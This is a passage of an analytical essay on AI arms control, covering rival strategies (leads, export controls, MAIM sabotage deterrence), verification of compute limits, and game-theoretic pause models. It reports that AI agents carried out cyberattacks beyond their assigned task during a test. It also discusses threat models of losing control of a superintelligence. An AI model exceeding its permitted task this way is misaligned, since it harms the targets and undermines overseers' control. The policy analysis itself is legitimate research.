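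## The fourth view: rely on a lead, denial and deterrence

A ban needs the consent of the rival that might build the weapon. Sceptics of arms control expect that rival to refuse, or to sign and then cheat. They would rather rely on what their own government can do alone or with its allies.

The strategist Colin Gray made the classic case against arms control in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states need arms control most when they might go to war, but the hostility that could lead to war also keeps them from agreeing to anything important. Once relations are good enough for an agreement, states hardly need one. Keith Payne, co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, quotes Gray on this point in his foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026).

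The missile treaty of 1987 fits Gray's paradox, since the Cold War was about to end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty fits less well, because Nixon signed it in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet ships were docked. Gray's defenders can reply that relations were thawing anyway, but if every agreement counts as proof of a thaw, nothing could count against the paradox. Many rivals are also somewhere in between, hostile enough to stumble into a war but preferring to avoid one.

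### Rules that bind one side

Dodge blames a century of disappointing agreements on several false beliefs in Washington, including that negotiations improve relations by themselves and that rivals arm because the United States does and would stop if the United States stopped. In 1972 many American officials expected that limits on missile defences would lead the Soviet Union to stop adding to its missiles. Instead, it greatly increased its strategic warheads. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia did not respond with a buildup, and the two countries signed a treaty that year to reduce their strategic forces.

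This history is less one-sided than it looks. The 1972 agreements capped missile launchers, not warheads, and the United States had already begun putting several warheads on a single missile. Dodge also says that no adversary reciprocated American restraint on nuclear testing, which is hard to reconcile with the long pause in confirmed tests by all five recognised nuclear powers. She proposes a fairly modest remedy, a "red team" of officials who would guard against these errors in future negotiations.

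Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further on AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American law would make American companies obey most limits, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also think inspectors would have little to inspect, since the same model can draft both contracts and phishing emails.

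Domestic law probably makes secret cheating harder for a democracy than for an autocracy. It doesn't stop a democracy from leaving a treaty, as the United States did in 2002, though leaving openly gives the other side warning. This difference between the two sides is a good reason to demand strict inspection, or terms under which cheating gains little, but it justifies refusing any agreement only if inspection is impossible. Inspectors can see a large data centre much more easily than they can see how someone uses a model.

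### Staying ahead with allies

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. Its members would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and slow their adversaries down. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of its benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually even their rivals would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

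He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg cite it as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in other countries' weapons programmes.

A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. If the United States were a year ahead, for instance, it could spend nine months making its systems safer and still finish first. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. He saw a lead partly as a way to get an agreement on better terms.

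This depends on whether the leader would slow down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built one.

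It is also unclear whether a country could keep its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the highest level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. People generally place AI companies at level two or three. A rival that steals a model's files can catch up without repeating the work of developing it. A rival can also train its own model on the answers the leading model gives to ordinary customers (distillation).

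### Denying a rival the means

Governments can also try to keep a rival from getting what it needs to build advanced AI. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. Dodge and Hochberg would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, access to chips over the internet, software and skilled workers. They put the life of the West's control over these inputs at between five and ten years. (By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, and they edited it.)

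Dodge and Hochberg admit that current export controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg present these leaks as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the leaks count equally against their own policy. They could reply that export controls still slow the rival when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one side evades slows only the side that complies.

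Denial mostly delays rivals, because training methods keep improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues estimated, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present systems in about two years. The leader would have better systems by then, so the value of the delay depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of ability or only from a wide gap between countries.

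DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million, and the model's release alarmed investors so much that Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. Amodei argued that R1 made export controls more important. Goldstein and Salib (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was to collaborate with China.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

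A government that cannot stay ahead might threaten to stop its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) describe how this could work in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disable the rival's project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to build a superintelligence.

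A government must first find out what its rival is building, early enough to act. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and so many chips, but researchers can improve the software almost anywhere. Mistakes could be disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there.

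The threat is also credible only if the attack would work and the government would be willing to carry it out. Even in wars between countries with skilled hackers, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target, and a well-funded AI project could use AI to fix its own weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

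The more damage an attack would do, the less likely it has to seem for the threat to deter a government. Suppose a finished project is worth 10 to a government and giving it up is worth 0. If an attack would end the project and leave the government 5 worse off than giving up, it will give up only if it thinks the chance of attack is above two-thirds. If the attack would leave it 20 worse off, a chance of just over one-third is enough. However, the most severe threats are also the ones that the government making them would be least willing to carry out.

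Both sides must know what would provoke an attack. This is difficult with AI, because it improves gradually and experts measure it poorly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from the nuclear stand-off, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. The rival must also take the threat seriously. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't believe that anyone would bomb a data centre to prevent it, so the threat can work only if leaders accept much of the theory behind MAIM.

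Finally, the fighting has to stop after the attack, so the government that lost a data centre must prefer accepting the loss to retaliating. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Even if all this worked, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would slow AI down but not stop it permanently, because better chips and methods would weaken this limit on computation, like any other. They think the delay might still be valuable. They are unsure whether MAIM or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

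### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei's advice has changed since 2024. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would shut autocracies out, according to The Decoder. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI models more slowly.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports two reasons for the change. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and during a test, OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

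He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which he conceded would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he discussed principles for AI legislation.

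Amodei still wanted to keep a lead. He said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, along with stronger protection against theft and distillation. These positions are consistent, because the further behind China is, the more time American companies can spend on safety. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from controls that held back Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

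Neither government welcomed the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The restrictions that would make a slowdown safe for the United States gave China a reason to distrust the proposal, much as the navy that protected British trade made Germany feel vulnerable.

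### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind a race: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

One danger is war. A country whose rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless has a strong reason to attack first. If its spies can steal the leader's work, it can keep up without attacking, but then the leader gains little by racing. If they can't, an attack becomes more tempting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger:

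- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing.
- The leader might hide its project, but this would be very difficult for a project so large.
- The rival might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped. To give one country a decisive advantage, the system would probably have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave its makers little time to work out how to control it.

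Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could end democracy in the country that built it. The few people who controlled it, perhaps in one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before a more capable one arrives. Laws and treaties take time too, and a race would not speed them up. They also question how much the winner would gain. A system slightly better than a rival's may not give a decisive advantage, so the winner might need a very long lead to get one.

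It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. If the United States did race, it could therefore prompt China to start racing too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest also makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

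### What the sceptics can reply

Much of this criticism does not apply to people who want a general lead in technology. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should develop AI as fast as possible, but they treat it as an industrial capability that strengthens a country in many ways, so their case does not depend on a superintelligence that settles the rivalry at once. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Export controls can also slow a rival without speeding up the country that imposes them.

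Sceptics can also say that a rational government might race even if it understood the danger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as being as bad as losing control, they will build one. But if Chinese developers also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint would cut humanity's risk of that outcome from 10 percent to 2 percent. And if an agreement that the Americans could check brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent, even leaders who cared only about their own country would prefer restraint.

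Both sides of the debate need to be consistent about whether a nuclear-armed country would attack a rival's data centres. If it would, a race could easily lead to war, but the threat of sabotage might prevent the race. If it wouldn't, a race is less likely to cause a war than Katzke and Futerman fear, but MAIM fails as a deterrent. A sceptic cannot rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain China and also assume that China would let the United States pull ahead undisturbed.

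### Deterrence as an unwritten agreement

A lead and export controls are real alternatives to an agreement, because they don't require the rival's cooperation. MAIM, however, is in effect an unwritten, self-enforcing agreement in which each government would hold back as long as the other did and would punish violations itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count it as racing, since it would slow both sides down.

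No legislature has to ratify an unwritten arrangement, and even a government that opposes arms control can take part. But the parties have no agreed way to decide whether a new data centre breaks the rules, so one of them may decide alone that it does and launch a cyberattack.

In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union said that future talks should reduce the incentive to strike first, partly by favouring weapons that could survive an attack. MAIM would require nearly the opposite, because AI projects would have to stay vulnerable for the threat of sabotage to deter anyone. Yet every government wants to protect its data centres from spies, and the security that Amodei recommends against theft would also keep out saboteurs. To keep the threat of sabotage credible, the United States and China might have to agree to limit how well they defended their most valuable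 computers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. By Gray's reasoning, states hostile enough to need such an agreement could not reach it.

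## Can rivals check each other without exposing themselves?

All four views require governments to know what their rivals are doing, so verification (the methods parties use to check each other's compliance) matters to sceptics of arms control as well as to its supporters.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons partly because inspections can expose military weaknesses. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see how well a base is defended, or how few of its tanks work. Many people blame the fear of secret cheating, but the paper argues that this can't be the whole explanation. A government could show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and both sides would then save the cost of arming.

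### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. A deal between them works only if inspections are good enough at catching violations that cheating isn't worth the risk. The inspections must also reveal so little else that the watching state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

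Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will not cheat if inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. If inspections reveal enough to help an attacker only at an 80 percent chance of detection, any level between 60 and 80 percent will work. But if even a 40 percent chance requires showing the rival how to win a war, no level of inspection can deter cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. The two states will then arm, even though both would prefer a deal.

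In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspections, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained by arming without a treaty, and both states would save money as long as neither cheated. Instead of waiting for trust, negotiators might therefore do better to design inspections that reveal less.

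The terms of a deal also affect how much inspection it needs. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters far more when the other side has none. Disarmament, the most ambitious ideal behind the second view, therefore requires the most intrusive inspections.

### Battleships, bombers and Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary".

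Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had monitored Germany's forces closely after the First World War, but Britain refused to accept them. The Admiralty feared that foreigners would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which its minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised at Locarno in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had known how low the stocks were. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

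In the most disturbing case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspections thorough enough to be convincing would have revealed how to reach him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

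American leaders mostly took Saddam's refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, much as a Soviet protest would have been proof of aggression by Acheson's reasoning. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between transparency and security. That conclusion is too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

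In the third case, the Cold War, a CIA report noted as early as 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also reveal more about American forces. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. So the trade-off arose in the arms races where it mattered most, though these cases cannot show how often it was the main reason talks failed.

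### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Almost every military technology has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask whether an observer can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the versions are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

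They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The easiest to control are distinctive and have few uses, like long-range missiles since about 1970. Warships are also distinctive, but ships are so widely used that governments have preferred to count warships from a distance. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, as Oppenheimer's consultants recognised in 1946, but countries have accepted inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their defences. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets in nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider military risks.

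Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. These include cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. Arms control has failed for nearly all of them, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major problems with verification.

Rivals can find it hard to check each other without exposing themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they discussed banning weapons that destroy satellites. During talks in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.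 Several rounds of talks failed, although the two governments agreed on detailed missile inspections in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the superpowers' agreement on missile limits in 1972, after they had failed to agree on a freeze in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe partly disagree, and credit changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but by the 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, and its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Better satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both helped, because the United States needed satellites good enough to tell a silo from a launch pad.

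The pattern is fairly strong, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only two ever fell into the easiest category. They also set aside other influences, such as the balance of power, and do not claim that technology alone determines whether rivals agree.

### Inspections that show less

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest example of negotiators easing the trade-off. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

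In the second round, the Americans asked for continuous access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether each departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the chance of detection was high enough. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections, concluding that their generals opposed them mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

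By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, because neither side wanted foreigners around its military sites indefinitely. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but finding it did not enable the United States to make Russia give it up.

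The START treaties on long-range weapons used similar methods. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' design, so they learned little beyond the number that the treaty limited.

### When doubt makes a deal possible

Better inspections don't explain why governments become willing to try them. Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides helped produce the 1987 treaty, and argues that political upheaval in a rival country can create such doubts.

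Suppose a government gains 4 from mutual restraint and loses 6 if it trusts a rival who cheats. Inspections subtract 1 whether or not the rival cheats, but they reduce the loss from cheating from 6 to 1 because the government can respond in time. If *p* is the chance that the rival will cheat, a deal without inspections is worth 4 − 10*p* on average, and a deal with them is worth 3 − 5*p*.

A government that sees a 10 percent chance of its rival cheating does best with a deal that has no inspections. At 90 percent, no deal is worth having. At 50 percent, a deal loses 1 on average without inspections but gains 0.5 with them. A hostile government that becomes less certain its rival will cheat may therefore accept a deal if it includes intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". The reverse is "hedging", in which governments that had relied on an informal understanding become less sure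 of each other and make a written agreement with light monitoring.

This theory is better at explaining when governments sign than whether they keep their word, since the next political change may undo the deal.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

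The inspection rules were the same as in 2010, but Russia now had more reason to fear what inspectors might pass on. Putin may also have wanted to put pressure on Washington over the war. Either way, inspections that are safe enough when rivals are on reasonable terms may become unacceptable in a crisis, when the other side most needs the information.

Russia also stopped sharing the data that the treaty required. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that both governments said they still observed the limits. Satellite images could show the number of silos and bombers, but not how many warheads were on each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

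Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not accept the offer and called for a better treaty that included China. China refused to take part, and Russia argued that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. After talks in Abu Dhabi that week, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for new negotiations soon. Six months later, Washington was still declining to hold them, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

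The blame in the headline is one-sided. A treaty that included China would cover more of the danger, but while Washington held out for one, no country was under any limits. American officials could reply that a renewed treaty without inspections would have restrained Russia only as much as Russia chose.

In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). The following month, the three leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, but that principle does not restore the limits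 or the inspections.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its code, and armies and businesses will use AI for so many things that few governments would allow such inspections. They suggest that states limit what they do with such technologies rather than what they possess. Other states could then respond only after the damage is done, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, and that would be too late for a technology that might kill everyone.

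However, their argument is mainly about software, and the most advanced AI also needs large amounts of equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips use about seven megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling, while sixteen use about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Inspectors may therefore be able to count large data centres, their chips and their power supply, but they would probably miss a small training run.

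*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known data centre or at a hidden site.

Inspectors could compare the computing a data centre declares with the amount its chips can provide. For example, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days of computing in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for only 240,000, the operator would have to show that the other 60,000 were idle or used for something harmless. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a declared job to check that it produces the claimed result.

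Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect such evidence, which differ widely in how close they are to being usable.

| Method | What it could reveal | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip has been doing | Some exist for cybersecurity, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems, including distrust of the chips' suppliers |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches what the operator declared | Research needed, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
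| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Research needed, along with secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Interviews with employees | Inconsistent stories about a project | Precedents exist, but skilled liars may pass |
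| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that are ready now depend on people revealing what they know, and nobody knows how often they would. The more precise methods would need years of engineering and testing against deliberate attempts to fool them. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that others were complying, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and a plausible answer may still fail against a government determined to cheat.

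The most promising of these devices resemble the sensor in the INF Treaty, since they would show a rival whether a computing job was allowed without revealing the model or the data. Their task is much harder, though, because they would have to determine what thousands of chips had computed, while the sensor had to recognise a missile as it left a factory. Someone could also tamper with them or use them for spying, so both sides would have to examine them closely.

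Inspections would also help a saboteur. Inspectors verifying a pause would learn where a rival keeps its chips, how it powers them and who runs them. A government that plans to deter its rival by threatening to disable the rival's data centres would want this information. The more openly the United States or China relies on that threat, the more reason the other has to refuse inspections, as Saddam Hussein did when he knew that Washington wanted to overthrow him.

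Algorithms are the hardest to check, because a better training method can fit in a short document or a researcher's memory. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of a limit on computing would not prove that the limit kept anyone safe.

### How long could a verified pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) imagines that two countries agree to pause AI development for three years when one is six months ahead. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Both also keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

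If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. This is longer than the original lead because about 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. By month 24, the follower has 16 times as much computing power, and a secret programme would catch up in 5.74 months. The leader then has less than half as much time to respond, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

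To find out when the pact would fail, Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the 1 from racing. When the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

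This is true once *p* reaches about 32 percent. If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 percent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The pact can therefore hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

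| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain lasts until month 18.9. After that, both countries could still deter cheating, but neither would think it worthwhile. *Plan A* calls for a five-year pause, so its supporters would need better terms than these.

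In Gan's model, the pact lasts until month 25.5 if it also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this, because pausing becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pact supportable through month 31.8, where the model stops applying because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Doubling that cost rules the pact out from the start. So does giving the follower as much computing power as the leader, with monitoring at its original cost, because the follower could then erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. A pause would therefore be harder to police between evenly matched rivals, though they might find it fairer.

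### What Gan's dates leave out

The calibration is illustrative. No evidence supports the particular values Gan gives to winning, racing or surviving, and he does not present the dates as forecasts. In the model, the pact would fail at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival passes it, even temporarily. In Gan's example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it would resume work when the pause ends. The follower would then gain much less from cheating than the model assumes, unless it could do something decisive while ahead.

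Deterrence in the model is also rather weak protection. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and few people would accept those odds for a technology that could end humanity. To raise the chance of catching it even to 50 percent, each country would lose 1.56 at the start of the pause, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from the pact.

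Greater danger can also make the pact harder to enforce. In the original example, governments think a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan also tests the risk in the scenario behind his model, where a race begun at the start of the pause would have an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pact can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

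Gan's most important omission is the security risk of transparency. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, whereas Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspections rarely prevents a deal. If inspections also helped a rival plan an attack, the pact could fail earlier than month 18.9 or never begin. Devices that revealed only compliance would therefore be valuable for more than their effect on the budget.

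In Gan's argument, the time a country needs to cheat shrinks only because both countries keep adding computing power. A pact that also froze their stocks of chips would remove that cause, and chips are among the easier parts of AI to count. The freeze would be expensive, since the same chips serve ordinary customers, and better algorithms could still shorten the time needed to cheat.

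## Do universal treaties and norms change what powerful states do?

International lawyers generally believe that governments keep most of the treaties they sign. This is weaker evidence that treaties change what governments do than it seems, because governments tend to join treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway.

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon that 80 of the world's 100 countries never wanted. All 80 join. So do five of the 20 countries that want the weapon, but four of them build it in secret and only one gives it up. Of the 85 members, 81 comply, or about 95 percent, while all 15 outsiders have the weapon. The treaty has changed the behaviour of only one country, but comparing members with outsiders makes it look very powerful. Social scientists call this a selection effect, because members and outsiders already differed before anyone joined.

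### Easy treaties and hard ones

Governments choose which treaties to sign, so a low rate of violations may only show that they chose easy ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrated this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music.

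The three political scientists use a treaty's "depth" to mean roughly what the earlier formula called ambition. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suspending cooperation for two rounds after a country cheats is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even ending cooperation permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deep treaties therefore need strong enforcement, and governments that won't support it will sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

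Cold War arms control fits this fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement on missiles froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later treaties on intermediate-range and long-range missiles required much larger cuts. Downs and colleagues accept these as possible exceptions but doubt that anyone can tell how much the treaties changed, since the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was disappearing.

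Barrett, who later made the Montreal Protocol his chief example of a self-enforcing treaty, wrote in 1994 that it might not have left the world much better off than if countries had acted separately. Most of the early cuts in CFCs came before the treaty was ratified. Governments later tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, so this criticism applies mainly to its first few years.

### Cheating, confusion and incapacity

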